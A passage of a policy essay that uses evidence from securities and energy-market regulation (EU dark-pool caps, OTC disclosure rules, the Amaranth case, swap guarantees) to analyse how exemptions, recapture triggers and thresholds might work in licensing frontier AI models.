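Suppose one follower thinks its model has a 50% chance of being refused a licence. Refusal would cost it the remaining $75 million of first-year profit, so this risk adds $37.5 million to the expected cost of applying and brings the total to $74.5 million. That company would train a smaller model even if doing so cost it 70% of its profit, whereas its four more confident competitors would apply for licences if they faced the same loss.

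### The missing data

Regulators can miscount share trading even though the basic quantities are public. Holloway (2026) reported in *London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds* that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had concluded that dark trading in London may be worth up to three times the value shown in official exchange data. The missing trades passed through banks and other private channels that took their prices from the London Stock Exchange.

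Anyone forecasting the effects of an AI licensing exemption has much less data, because nobody outside the companies can count the models trained with slightly more or less than 10^26 operations, or those used only in-house. Compliance costs under California's law would help estimate the cost of fees and testing, but not the cost of waiting for approval, because that law doesn't require approval.

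The two most important numbers, and the hardest to find, are how much profit a developer loses by training a slightly weaker model and how much danger remains after a developer moves to a substitute. Past prices and sales of models of different strengths could give a rough estimate of the lost profit, if companies shared them with the regulator. Testers could estimate the remaining danger for smaller models by running the same hazard tests on models of several sizes. For in-house models, they would also need records of security failures and of the tasks the company gives the model.

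There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a regulator could ask each one, in confidence, what it plans to train and what it would do under the proposed licence. Companies that dislike the licence would have a reason to exaggerate how readily they would leave. The regulator could discourage this by requiring a signed plan before the law takes effect and comparing it a year later with what the company trained. That comparison would also provide the first real evidence of how much activity the exemptions had drawn.

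## Closing an exemption without pushing activity into another

Lawmakers can end an exemption that draws more activity than they intended, but the firms that used it may move to another exempt form of the same business instead of returning to the regulated one. Securities regulators have tried several times to push activity back, and economists have measured where it went.

### Europe's cap on dark pools

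EU law requires trading venues to publish orders before executing them, and dark pools rely on waivers from that duty. The most important is the reference price waiver, which lets a venue match hidden orders at a price taken from another market, usually the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Another waiver covers trades that two parties negotiate privately.

In 2018 the EU capped the use of both waivers, separately for each company's shares. A venue that had used them for more than 4% of all trading in a share over the previous twelve months had to stop for six months. If all venues together exceeded 8%, every venue had to stop. Block trades were exempt and didn't count towards either cap. The minimum size of a block ranged from €15,000 to €650,000, depending on how heavily the share traded.

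The overall cap dealt with the problem of many small venues that each stay below a threshold. Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, report that this cap caused 97.5% of the bans in their sample. They find no bunching just below 8%, probably because no single pool could control the total.

The first bans took effect on 12 March 2018. Johann and colleagues compared 614 banned shares with 468 others in the two months before and after. Banned shares tended to belong to smaller companies and were more often British, so the researchers gave extra weight to unbanned shares that had looked likely to be banned. They also compared shares just above and just below the 8% cap. Finally, they looked at 24 shares that should have been banned in March but were not banned until April because venues had submitted faulty data. Trading in these shares changed much less in March than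 trading in the banned ones, then shifted in the same way once their own ban began.

Trading under the reference price waiver fell from 5.25% of volume in the banned shares to zero. The table gives the researchers' estimates of where the bans moved that trading.

| Destination | How it works | Gain in market share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public trading | Shows orders continuously | About 1 point |
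| Periodic auctions | Collect orders for less than a second, then trade them all at one price | 1.3 points |
| Internalising dealers | Trade with customers using the dealer's own money | 0.8 points |
| Dark venues for block trades | Match large hidden orders | 0.6 points |

Almost three times as much trading moved to the other opaque venues as to ordinary public trading. Even the one-point gain for public trading is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in the main comparison but not in the comparison limited to shares near the cap.

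Periodic auctions gained the most because the law counts them as transparent. They publish a likely price and volume during each auction, but an auction lasts less than a second, and they show nothing the rest of the time. A patient investor could therefore use one much like a dark pool. The EU had adopted the cap in 2014, so venue operators had almost four years to develop such alternatives.

The bans had little effect on the quality of the public market. The gap between buying and selling prices and the quantity on offer at the best prices did not change, but share prices became slightly less efficient. *Banning Dark Pools* (2021), a study published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that neither the ban nor its later suspension in the UK made a significant difference to what large investors paid to complete their orders. Using periodic auctions was associated with lower costs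 only while dark trading was banned, which suggests that investors were using them as a replacement.

Even a perfectly enforced cap could not have changed much. In the banned shares, 54% of trading already took place outside continuous public markets, and small dark-pool trades made up only about a tenth of that 54%.

In October 2025 the EU replaced the two caps with a single one. Venues must stop using the reference price waiver for a share for three months if trading under the waiver exceeds 7% of EU trading in that share over twelve months, according to *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. FX News Group's *Cboe Europe to implement changes to Volume Cap Mechanism* (2025) reports that Cboe's European exchange would reject orders submitted under a suspended waiver.

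The new cap is probably looser than the old 8% cap for many shares, even though the percentage is lower. For the median company in Johann and colleagues' sample, privately negotiated trades made up about 23% of the total that counted towards the old cap. A typical share at the 8% cap would therefore have had only about 6.2% of its trading under the reference price waiver, which is below the new limit. The ban is also half as long, and venues no longer face a separate 4% cap. The single cap covers only the reference price waiver, so traders in a banned share can still move to periodic auctions or dealers, as they did in 2018.

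### Companies that left the Bulletin Board

The US rule of 1999 applied to companies rather than trades. NASD, the dealers' association, ran the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service that displayed dealers' prices for shares not listed on an exchange or Nasdaq. It covered about 6,500 securities, according to an NASD notice from the time held by FINRA. Many of the companies published no financial reports. The SEC worried that the public confused the Bulletin Board with a regulated market, and that its official-looking price screen made unknown companies seem reliable.

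In January 1999 the SEC approved a rule requiring these companies to file current financial reports with the SEC or with a banking or insurance regulator. The NASD phased it in over a year, ending in June 2000. According to Molitor's *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?*, the NASD reviewed 5,601 companies and removed 3,187, of which only 205 later qualified to return.

The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that when the rule removed a company from the OTCBB, dealers could still quote it in the Pink Sheets, a private service that did not require companies to file reports. The number of securities in the Pink Sheets rose from about 1,000 to 4,000.

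Investors there had little information about companies. The first dealer to quote a company had to hold some basic facts about it, including unaudited accounts, but later dealers could rely on the existing quotes. Investors had to ask for the information and might not be able to find the dealer that had it. Molitor wonders whether regulators had just moved fraud and manipulation from one venue to the other.

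Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, grouped companies by how the rule affected them and compared them with small Nasdaq companies. More than 2,600 companies, about three-quarters of those that had not been filing, moved to the Pink Sheets. These companies lost market value, and their shares became harder to trade.

The companies that stayed did better, though not in every respect. Shares in those that began filing became easier to trade, but their prices had fallen when the rule was announced, so investors apparently expected the costs to exceed the benefits. Shares in companies that had filed all along became easier to trade and rose in price, though those companies did nothing new. Bushee and Leuz think this may be because the departure of companies that didn't file improved the Bulletin Board's reputation, or because better information about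 some companies helped investors judge the others.

*The Twilight Zone* (2017) supports the view that moving hurt the market for a company's shares. Shares were harder to trade and more prone to crashes in the Pink Sheets than on the Bulletin Board, and both problems were worse still in the "Grey Market", where dealers publish no quotes. Weaker companies probably gather in the less regulated markets, which would explain part of the difference. But the study also used companies that changed venue, and found that companies disclosing more had better markets for their shares.

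The 1999 rule therefore improved the Bulletin Board by sending the least informative companies elsewhere. Most of the market eventually followed them. By 2015 the Bulletin Board quoted fewer than 500 stocks on average, while the Pink Sheets' successor quoted almost 10,000.

### Closing the Pink Sheets route in 2021

The SEC returned to the problem two decades later, when it adopted amendments in September 2020 that barred dealers from publishing quotes for an OTC company that did not make current information public. The requirement now applied to public quotes on any OTC service, so a company that did not disclose this information could not keep its quotes by moving to another service. Companies had until 28 September 2021 to comply.

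Bartlett and Honigsberg's *When Disclosure Pays* studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had published no current information when the SEC announced the final rule. The issuers of about 800 began to disclose before the deadline. The other securities moved to the "Expert Market", where the public cannot see the quotes and dealers may only pass on orders that customers bring them.

Bartlett and Honigsberg measured what happened immediately after each company disclosed or lost its quotes. Among companies that stayed silent, the average number of dealers making a market in their shares fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the proportion with both buying and selling prices dropped from about 90% to below 15%. Companies that began to disclose attracted more dealers, and their shares beat the market by 19.5% over three days. Even companies that reported no revenue gained, so investors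 seem to have been responding to the commitment to disclose, or to the survival of public trading, rather than to good news.

Only about a quarter of the silent companies complied, roughly the same proportion as in 1999. The two groups are hard to compare, because the later rule required less information and many of the companies it covered had avoided disclosure for years. Even so, closing the alternative did not persuade most of them to comply. Its main effect was to leave silent companies without a public market instead of moving them to another. That protected new investors but hurt existing shareholders, who had not chosen silence and could no longer sell easily. Bartlett and Honigsberg point out that a company's insiders decide whether to disclose and may not decide in everyone's interest.

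### Canada and Australia raise the price of hidden trading

New rules in Canada (October 2012) and Australia (May 2013) kept dark trading legal but made it more expensive for the traders who supplied it. Except for large orders, a hidden order could trade with an incoming one only if it offered a meaningfully better price than the public market. In Canada, the price had to be better by at least one price step, or half a step if the best buying and selling prices were one step apart.

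Suppose the best public bid is $10.00 and the best public offer is $10.01. Before the rule, a trader with a hidden order could sell to a retail customer at $10.009, a tenth of a cent better than the public offer. After it, the trader had to sell at $10.005 or lower. On 1,000 shares, the customer's saving rose from $1 to at least $5, which could turn the trader's profit into a loss. A dark pool that matched everyone at the midpoint of $10.005 could continue as before.

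Canada's rule applied to hidden orders wherever traders placed them, so traders could not escape it by hiding orders on public exchanges, the other form of dark trading that Comerton-Forde mentions in *Regulating dark trading*. Much of the trading that the rule made unprofitable involved professional traders filling retail orders, and the retail orders largely moved to public exchanges.

Foley and Putniņš found that dark trading in these two countries was beneficial in pools where hidden orders rest at several prices. They found no consistent effect for midpoint pools, according to Johann and colleagues. The rules therefore placed the heaviest restrictions on the type of dark trading that seemed to be helping. The rules moved trading in the intended direction, but that is not evidence that investors ended up better off.

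### The US trade-at experiment

A trade-at rule lets a venue fill an order at the best public price only if it was already displaying an order at that price. Otherwise, it must offer a better price or send the order to a venue that was displaying the best public price. US regulators tested such a rule on the shares of smaller companies in a pilot between 2016 and 2018.

The pilot's main purpose was to test wider price steps. It assigned about 1,200 companies to three equal groups and kept others as a control. Stocks in all three groups had to be quoted in steps of five cents instead of one. Those in the second and third groups generally had to trade in five-cent steps too, and the third group was also subject to the trade-at rule. Because the last two groups had the same price steps, any difference between them should be due to the trade-at rule.

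Suppose the best public offer to sell was $10.05 and the best bid was $10.00. In the group without the trade-at rule, a dealer who had displayed no quote could fill a customer's buy order at $10.05. In the trade-at group, the dealer generally had to beat that price, for example by trading at the midpoint of $10.025. Block trades were exempt, and on retail orders the dealer had to beat the price by only half a cent.

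Dark trading fell in the trade-at group. Johann and colleagues report that Farley, Kelley and Puckett (2018) found no resulting change in market quality. The result comes from small companies with unusually wide price steps, so it may not hold for the largest shares. Firms also knew that the pilot would end after two years, so they had little reason to build new venues around it. A permanent rule might have produced more inventive responses, as Europe's cap did.

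### Why some rules returned trading and others moved it sideways

| Rule | What it did | Close substitute left open | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU caps, 2018 | Banned small dark-pool trades in some shares | Periodic auctions, dealers, block venues | Mostly sideways |
| Bulletin Board rule, 1999 | Made companies file reports to stay on one service | Pink Sheets | Mostly sideways |
| OTC quotation rule, 2021 | Made disclosure a condition of public quotes on any service | None with public quotes | A quarter complied; the rest lost their public market |
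| Price improvement, 2012–13 | Made hidden orders offer better prices | Midpoint matching, large orders | In Canada, retail orders largely returned to exchanges |
| US trade-at pilot, 2016–18 | Stopped hidden venues from merely matching public prices | Midpoint matching, large orders | Dark trading fell |

The number of close substitutes explains most of the pattern. The EU and the NASD each tied their duties to a particular kind of venue, so firms could find a similar service just outside the definition. The SEC's 2021 rule instead covered the feature that concerned the regulator, public quotation, on every OTC service, and Canada's rule did the same for hidden orders on every venue.

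A price-based rule also affects different people from a ban. When the EU banned small midpoint trades, it mostly affected patient investors who wanted above all to hide their orders, and they moved to the next most private venue. A price-improvement rule lets people with a strong reason to trade in the dark continue if they can offer a better price. It mainly drives out trades that were dark because a dealer made a small profit from keeping them dark. A retail customer buying 100 shares has little to hide, and so loses little if the order goes to an exchange.

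However, a change in price brings activity back only if it also applies to the alternatives, or if the alternatives are poor. The 1999 rule did not ban any company from the Bulletin Board, but it made staying more expensive while the Pink Sheets remained cheap, and most of the affected companies left.

The evidence for these explanations is limited. The Canadian and Australian rules and the trade-at pilot all changed prices and applied to several kinds of venue, so they cannot show which feature mattered more. The rules also dealt with different markets, and a company choosing whether to publish accounts has much more at stake than a broker choosing where to send an order.

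### Ending an exemption for small AI developers

Suppose a law requires a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but requires none for internal use. It exempts small developers that meet conditions like those in the earlier worked exemption, including security, testing and incident reports. Some of the exempt models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, so lawmakers decide to end the exemption.

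A start-up that had been selling access to its model could apply for a licence, train a smaller model, close, or stop selling access and use the model itself. The last option would end a business whose customers want to talk to the model. But a company that sells chemists access to a molecule-design model could run the model in-house and sell them finished designs. The chemists would get most of what they had before, and the company might no longer count as having released anything. Activity would then move to internal use, as some trading in Europe moved to periodic auctions.

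Closing the exemption could leave the regulator worse off. While the start-up was exempt, it had to secure its weights and let officials test the model. Those duties were conditions of the exemption, so they would end with it unless the law preserved them. If the start-up then kept the model in-house, it would have no AI-specific duties. Similarly, companies removed from the Bulletin Board moved to a service where investors could learn even less about them.

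Closing an exemption could raise or lower total risk, depending on how risky models become when developers take them in-house. Suppose ten exempt models carry 6 points of risk each, and a licence would reduce that to 4. Four developers get a licence, which removes 8 points. The other six take their models in-house. If in-house models carry 5 points each, because the public can no longer misuse them, the move removes another 6 points. If they carry 8 points each, because nobody tests them or checks their security, the move adds 12 points and total risk rises by 4. These numbers are invented, but the regulator would need to estimate the real ones before closing the exemption.

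The securities evidence best supports regulating the substitute activity before closing the exemption. Lawmakers could require security, testing and incident reports for every model above 10^26 operations, whether or not its developer released it. If they had good reasons to let companies use their own models without waiting for approval, they could require a licence only for release. A developer that moved in-house would then avoid the licence but still have to meet the basic safeguards.

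This would also change the choice developers face. Suppose applying for a licence would cost a start-up $13 million, including the profit lost while it waits, and going in-house would cost it $10 million in lost sales, so it would go in-house. If basic safeguards were required for any model at $4 million a year, and the $13 million already covered them, going in-house would cost $14 million and the start-up would apply. Free testing or a quicker review could have the same effect by making the licence cheaper. Neither would persuade a developer that expects to be refused, so the safeguards would have to be strong enough to manage the risks of using its model in-house.

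Lawmakers would also have to define release by what outsiders can do with a model. Customers have access to a model if they type requests into a web page and a program passes them on to it, even if the company describes its product as a design service. The case is harder if the company's chemists decide which requests to accept and check every answer. Their review might prevent misuse, or it might be a formality. A regulator could require a licence when outsiders' requests largely determine what the model does, and exempt companies whose staff make a real decision about each request.

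A long notice period can also help firms avoid a new rule. Europe's venue operators used the years between the law and the first bans to prepare substitutes, and an AI developer could use the time to redesign its product and exploit the internal-use gap. But a very short period would be unfair to start-ups that had followed the rules and needed time to apply for a licence. Lawmakers could extend the basic safeguards to in-house models immediately and give exempt developers a year to get a licence for release.

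Some start-ups will close whatever the terms, just as most OTC companies that had not been disclosing gave up their public quotes rather than start. A company that closes still has its model's weights, which its creditors may want to sell. The conditions on security and transfer should therefore keep applying to every model trained under the exemption until its owner gets a licence or deletes the weights.

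## Bringing exempt activity back under the licence when it grows

Lawmakers can use a recapture trigger to withdraw an exemption only from activity that has become too important to exempt. US energy markets had no effective trigger between 2000 and 2008, as a hedge fund's trading in 2006 showed.

### The Enron loophole

A US futures exchange needs the approval of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), which traded natural gas futures, therefore had to watch for manipulation and police the size of traders' positions. It employed nearly 60 people to do this.

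The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted electronic markets in energy and metals from these duties if only large companies and institutions traded there, each for its own account. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), Congress added the exemption at the request of the energy company Enron and others, so critics called it the "Enron loophole". By 2006 the main beneficiary was ICE, a young electronic market. Its most important gas contract was a swap that paid out according to the NYMEX futures price, so traders could use either contract for the same purpose. Laws against fraud and manipulation still applied to ICE, but it had no duty to monitor trading or limit traders' positions.

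Under the 2000 Act, an exempt market had to publish trading data if the CFTC found that it played a significant part in setting prices for the physical commodity. The CFTC (2004) later revised the rules for this. This was a mild requirement, and by mid-2007 the CFTC had never made such a finding. It was also short of staff to make one. Its workforce had fallen from about 560 in 1998 to about 450, and its annual budget was smaller than what the NASD, the securities dealers' association, spent on computers.

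### How Amaranth moved its positions

In 2006 Amaranth, a hedge fund with $8 billion, bet that winter gas would rise in price relative to gas for earlier delivery. It bought winter contracts and sold contracts for months such as September and October. At times it held 40% of all outstanding NYMEX winter gas contracts.

NYMEX reviewed any trader with more than 12,000 contracts in a single month, but it could let the trader keep them. Amaranth passed that level almost every month, and NYMEX repeatedly raised its allowance. NYMEX also did not know Amaranth's full position. On 24 July it knew that Amaranth had sold 54,074 September contracts on NYMEX, but not that the fund had sold another 16,879 on ICE.

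On 8 August NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its September position, which was about 45% of the outstanding futures for that month. Amaranth moved much of it into October, and on 10 August NYMEX called the October position unacceptable. Amaranth then cut its NYMEX positions and built up equivalent ones on ICE. The table shows how many more contracts Amaranth had sold than bought.

| Date in 2006 | Market | September contracts | October contracts |
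|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | NYMEX futures | 53,979 | 47,995 |
| 9 August | NYMEX futures | 24,290 | 73,210 |
| 10 August | NYMEX futures | 24,277 | 63,994 |
| 21 August | NYMEX and ICE | 56,423 | 113,451 |
| 29 August | NYMEX and ICE | 104,707 | 90,232 |

On 11 August NYMEX told Amaranth that it was comfortable with the reduced September position. Less than three weeks later, the fund's combined September position on NYMEX and ICE was almost twice the size that had worried NYMEX, and most of it was on ICE. A one-cent price change on 100,000 contracts was worth $10 million. Amaranth's lead trader had said in April that ICE had no limits as contracts expired. When he predicted that the CFTC would ask about a later price spike, another trader replied: "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

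Prices moved against Amaranth, which lost more than $2 billion by mid-September and collapsed. The subcommittee's majority staff concluded that its trading had inflated winter prices, and that utilities and their customers had paid the difference. The minority staff were less certain. They thought Amaranth might sometimes have been following the market, and that prices may have fallen because the hurricane season was quiet. Both groups still wanted NYMEX and ICE to face the same oversight.

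NYMEX's delay was also a failure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledged that NYMEX knew enough by the end of May to order a reduction and chose not to. But when NYMEX finally acted, the exemption made its order almost useless.

### The significant price discovery contract

Congress responded in June 2008. It kept the exemption for electronic markets but withdrew it from any "significant price discovery contract", meaning a contract whose price strongly influences what people pay elsewhere. The CFTC's *Significant Price Discovery Contracts on Exempt Commercial Markets* (2009) explains the four criteria:

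- Price linkage: the contract's value depends on the price of a regulated contract.
- Arbitrage: the two prices are so closely related that traders regularly trade one contract against the other.
- Material price reference: buyers and sellers of the physical commodity base their own prices on the contract.
- Material liquidity: there is enough trading in the contract to affect other markets.

A contract did not have to meet all four criteria, and the CFTC declined to turn them into a formula. It used numerical thresholds only to decide which contracts to examine more closely. A market had to notify the CFTC of any contract that averaged at least five trades a day over a quarter if the market also sold the contract's price data or if the contract's price closely tracked another contract's. "Closely" meant within 2.5% on at least 95% of days. If the NYMEX price was $5.00, for example, the exempt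 contract's price was close enough if it fell between about $4.88 and $5.12. In a quarter with 63 trading days, the two prices had to be that close on at least 60 days.

The CFTC then invited comments for 30 days before making its decision. An airline trade association wanted a ruling within 14 days of the comment period ending, but the CFTC thought this too short for a complex case and promised only a "reasonable" time. A market with its first significant contract had 90 days to show that it was monitoring trading, controlling large positions and meeting seven other principles. For each later significant contract, it had 30 days. The CFTC explained in a 2010 order that the new duties applied only to a market's significant contracts.

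The first case, the CFTC's *Order Finding That the ICE Henry Financial LD1 Fixed Price Contract* (2009), concerned a gas contract of the kind Amaranth had used. The CFTC gave notice on 12 June 2009 and ruled 42 days later that the contract was significant. ICE declared itself a registered entity within three days, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *ICE agrees to be regulated after CFTC ruling on gas contract* (2009). By then, almost three years had passed since Amaranth moved its positions.

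Later cases were slower. The CFTC took about six months to rule that a contract tied to gas prices at the southern Californian border was significant (CFTC, *Order Finding That the Socal Border Financial Basis Contract*, 2010). It took more than eight months to publish its finding that a carbon contract was not (CFTC, *Order Finding That the Carbon Financial Instrument Contract*, 2010). The CFTC (2010) also left a contract on Permian Basin gas exempt because it failed three of the four criteria. The trigger could therefore separate important contracts from minor ones on the same platform.

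A market could also ask the CFTC to lift the duties if a contract had not been significant for at least 12 months. The duties ended automatically after a year with no trading and no open positions.

Deals that brokers arranged by telephone remained a gap in the rules. The Senate minority staff had warned that tighter rules for electronic markets could push traders towards these brokers, and HoustonStreet, another exempt electronic market, raised the same problem in 2009. The CFTC replied that it had no authority to apply its reporting rules directly to most of those deals.

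The trigger did not last long enough to show whether traders would have moved, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 repealed the exemption itself. The Act required platforms on which many traders could deal in swaps with one another to register, either as exchanges or as a new type of venue called a swap execution facility. This requirement applied regardless of how important a platform's contracts were.

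### The SEC's power over very large trading systems

The SEC can require an alternative trading system to register as an exchange if, in three of the previous four quarters, the system handled at least 40% of the dollar volume in a class of securities, or at least 50% in one security and 5% in its class. The SEC must first hear from the system's operator and decide that the exemption no longer serves the public interest. These thresholds are in addition to the lower volume tests in Regulation ATS.

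When the SEC adopted the rule in 1998, it saw no need to use this power against any existing system. It appears never to have used it since, probably because the thresholds are so high. Alternative trading systems in listed shares together handled only about 9.5% of US trading in 2025, so a system that absorbed all the others would still be far below 40%. A system might reach 50% in a thinly traded share, but it would also need 5% of the whole class, and in 2009 no dark pool had more than 1.3%. Off-exchange trading has grown to about half the market, but none of these systems has come close to triggering the power.

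### Choices in designing a trigger

| | Energy markets, 2000 | Energy markets, 2008 | Alternative trading systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Influence on physical prices | Influence on other prices, under four criteria | Share of dollar volume |
| Who applies it | CFTC | Market notifies; CFTC decides | SEC |
| Speed | No finding by mid-2007 | Six weeks to several months, then up to 90 days to comply | At least three quarters, then a hearing and decision |
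| Status during the review | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt from exchange registration |
| Consequence | Publish trading data | Exchange-like duties for one contract | Register as an exchange |

The measure used to bring exempt activity back under the licence should track the harm the licence is meant to prevent. ICE's gas contract mattered because its price and the NYMEX price moved together, and the 2008 criteria tested for this link directly. Market share is a less direct sign of importance.

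The 2008 rule also divided the work sensibly between the market and the CFTC. The market had the data, so it had to report when a contract passed the numerical tests, but the CFTC decided whether the contract was significant. The CFTC also had to carry out its own review at least once a year, so a market could not avoid a finding by failing to report.

The process was weakest on speed. Even the first case took 42 days to decide, with up to 90 more allowed for compliance. Amaranth had reached a position of more than 100,000 contracts three weeks after NYMEX's first call. No careful investigation could have kept up, so the rules for the period before a decision matter as much as the deadline. A temporary freeze on larger positions would have limited the damage while the regulator investigated, though it might have penalised traders whose contracts turned out to be unimportant.

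### Capability tests as an AI trigger

The closest AI equivalent of the price test would compare exempt models with licensed ones. Suppose a regulator has a set of 100 dangerous tasks, such as steps in designing a pathogen, and the least capable model that needs a licence for safety reasons completes 40 of them. The regulator could review any exempt model that completes at least 36. As with gas contracts, the score would trigger a review but not decide its outcome, because a model can do well on a test without giving an attacker much practical help.

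One important weakness in the comparison is that an AI developer can hide what its model can do more easily than ICE could disguise its prices, which traders were paying. The developer can avoid the tests, run them badly or train its model to fail them. The regulator would therefore need the power to test exempt models itself. It would also have to repeat the tests when circumstances changed, since users can make an old model more capable by connecting it to new tools.

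A freeze could protect the public during the review. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations scores 37 on 1 April. From that day, the developer could keep serving its existing customers but could not publish the weights, transfer them or use the model to train a successor. The regulator would have until 1 May to decide whether the model needed a licence. If it did, the developer would have until 30 July to apply, or would have to suspend the model at once if the danger was serious. A freeze would not help with weights the developer had already published, so open-weight models would need the test before release.

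### Incidents and emergency orders

An accident or theft can reveal a danger that tests missed. For its top tier of developers, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order a new outside assessment after a critical safety incident. The developer's verifier would also have to report within seven days if new information or unexpected abilities undermined its earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate.

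These provisions tighten supervision of the companies that the bill already covers most strictly. An incident does not move a smaller developer into a stricter tier, so a laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if thieves stole the weights of its best model.

Congress could require a developer that has such an incident to meet the next tier's duties for two years. This would give developers a reason to hide incidents, though the bill's penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million a day, would partly offset it. Applying the rule only to actual thefts, losses of control and serious harm, and not to near misses, would further reduce the incentive to hide incidents.

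Emergency orders are faster because the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before finishing a technical assessment, and without warning if the danger was too close to give one. The order could stop a model entirely or block only certain users or uses. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

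An emergency order only interrupts an activity. If the Secretary served one on 1 March, it could last until 15 April, and a final order issued that day would lapse on 14 July unless renewed. The developer would then return to its previous tier. An order would work as a recapture trigger only if the bill also required the developer to meet stricter duties before resuming.

The orders also depend on the compute threshold, because the Secretary could name only a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order would normally extend to modified versions of that model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. But an order could not cover an independently trained model at 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it proved to be. For such a model, officials would have to rely on other laws, such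 as export controls.

### A threshold that can only rise

The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions only a power to "increase, by rule" the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and the bill itself contains no power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted".

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best cover developers and models posing catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and must consider advances in hardware and algorithms. Although cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the evidence supported a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could publish that conclusion but would have to leave the threshold at 10^26.

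There are reasonable arguments for letting officials raise thresholds but not lower them. A developer planning an expensive run just below a threshold would know that an official could not suddenly bring it under the law. Regulators may be tempted to expand their own authority, and voters can more easily hold Congress responsible for regulating new companies. Inflation and cheaper computing will also make fixed thresholds cover more firms each year, and raising them would prevent an expansion that Congress never chose.

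These are good reasons to make lowering a threshold difficult, but weaker ones for making it impossible. Developers would lobby for increases knowing that the Under Secretary could not later go below the original level in response to new dangers. The Under Secretary might not even be able to undo an increase. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and then discovered dangerous models at 5 × 10^26, returning to 10^26 would be a reduction, which the text does not authorise. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, so a court might allow it, but a cautious official might refuse a sensible increase for fear that it could not be reversed.

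Other AI laws are more flexible. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold as technology changes. California's SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature but requires a state agency to recommend updates every year.

Congress could allow the licensing threshold to be lowered while protecting developers' plans. The law could bar any threshold below 10^25 operations, apply a reduction only to training runs that begin at least 180 days later, and cancel the reduction after two years unless Congress approves it. This process would still be slow, and it would cover every developer above the new threshold, including many with harmless models. The 2008 approach is better suited to a single dangerous model. The regulator would publish its evidence, hear from the developer and bring that model under the licence, then lift the requirement if later tests showed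 that the model no longer added to the danger.

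## Covering activity moved abroad

A licence can cover a model only if the law applies to somebody who controls it. US banks used a similar gap after the 2008 financial crisis, taking many of their swaps outside new US rules by changing a few words in the contracts.

### How banks removed the guarantees

In an interest rate swap, one party usually pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and receives a rate that moves with the market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC authority over swap dealers. According to the CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020), the Act covered activity abroad only if it had a "direct and significant connection" to US commerce or was an attempt to evade the rules.

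In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance on what those words meant. A US bank's foreign affiliate came under many of the rules if its US parent guaranteed its swaps. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson 2015) explains that almost every contract then carried such a guarantee, so the test looked broad. But a footnote in the guidance counted only explicit promises of support, and the banks saw that they could avoid those rules by deleting the promise.

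When a New York bank guarantees its London affiliate's swap with a German manufacturer, the manufacturer can claim against the bank if the affiliate fails to pay. Without the guarantee, the manufacturer can claim only against the affiliate, but the traders and the payments can stay the same. Clients paid much the same prices after losing this protection. Some may have assumed that the parent would rescue its affiliate anyway, and others had little choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

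By mid-2014 the five biggest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, by one lawyer's estimate. US banks' recorded trading of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Levinson reports that the banks were trading as actively as ever, but the data now showed their London trades as trades by European banks.

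The banks said European exchanges were turning them away to avoid CFTC jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave. The industry's trade body, ISDA, replied to critics in *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* (2014) that foreign regulators still covered the trades, under rules much like the American ones. The Federal Reserve also supervised the banks' worldwide business. Critics answered that the losses could still reach the United States, as they had in 2008, when the insurer AIG needed a $182 billion rescue after its London office made disastrous swap trades.

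### The regulator's response and the current rule

The CFTC wrote to the five banks to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In May 2016 it decided when its collateral rules would apply abroad. That October it proposed that foreign subsidiaries whose accounts were consolidated with a US parent's should count their swaps towards the registration threshold, even without a guarantee. It withdrew the proposal in January 2020.

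The current rule dates from July 2020. A guarantee still counts, but only if it gives the customer "explicit recourse" to a US person, according to Mondaq's *CFTC adopts new cross-border rules for SDs and MSPs*. The rule also covers a "significant risk subsidiary", a large foreign subsidiary of a large US company, whether or not the parent guarantees its swaps. This category excludes any subsidiary whose home country has comparable capital and collateral rules, and any whose parent group the Federal Reserve supervises.

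The CFTC's chairman at the time defended these exclusions in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* (Tarbert, 2020). He wanted to catch the next AIG without repeating the work of other regulators. Better Markets' *Comment Letter on Cross Border Application of the Registration Thresholds* had objected that the proposed version would exclude "almost all" foreign subsidiaries. The final rule does leave the big banks' unguaranteed affiliates largely to other supervisors. That is defensible in banking because those supervisors exist, but an AI law that copied the exclusions would often leave foreign affiliates with no supervisor at all.

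### The $8 billion threshold

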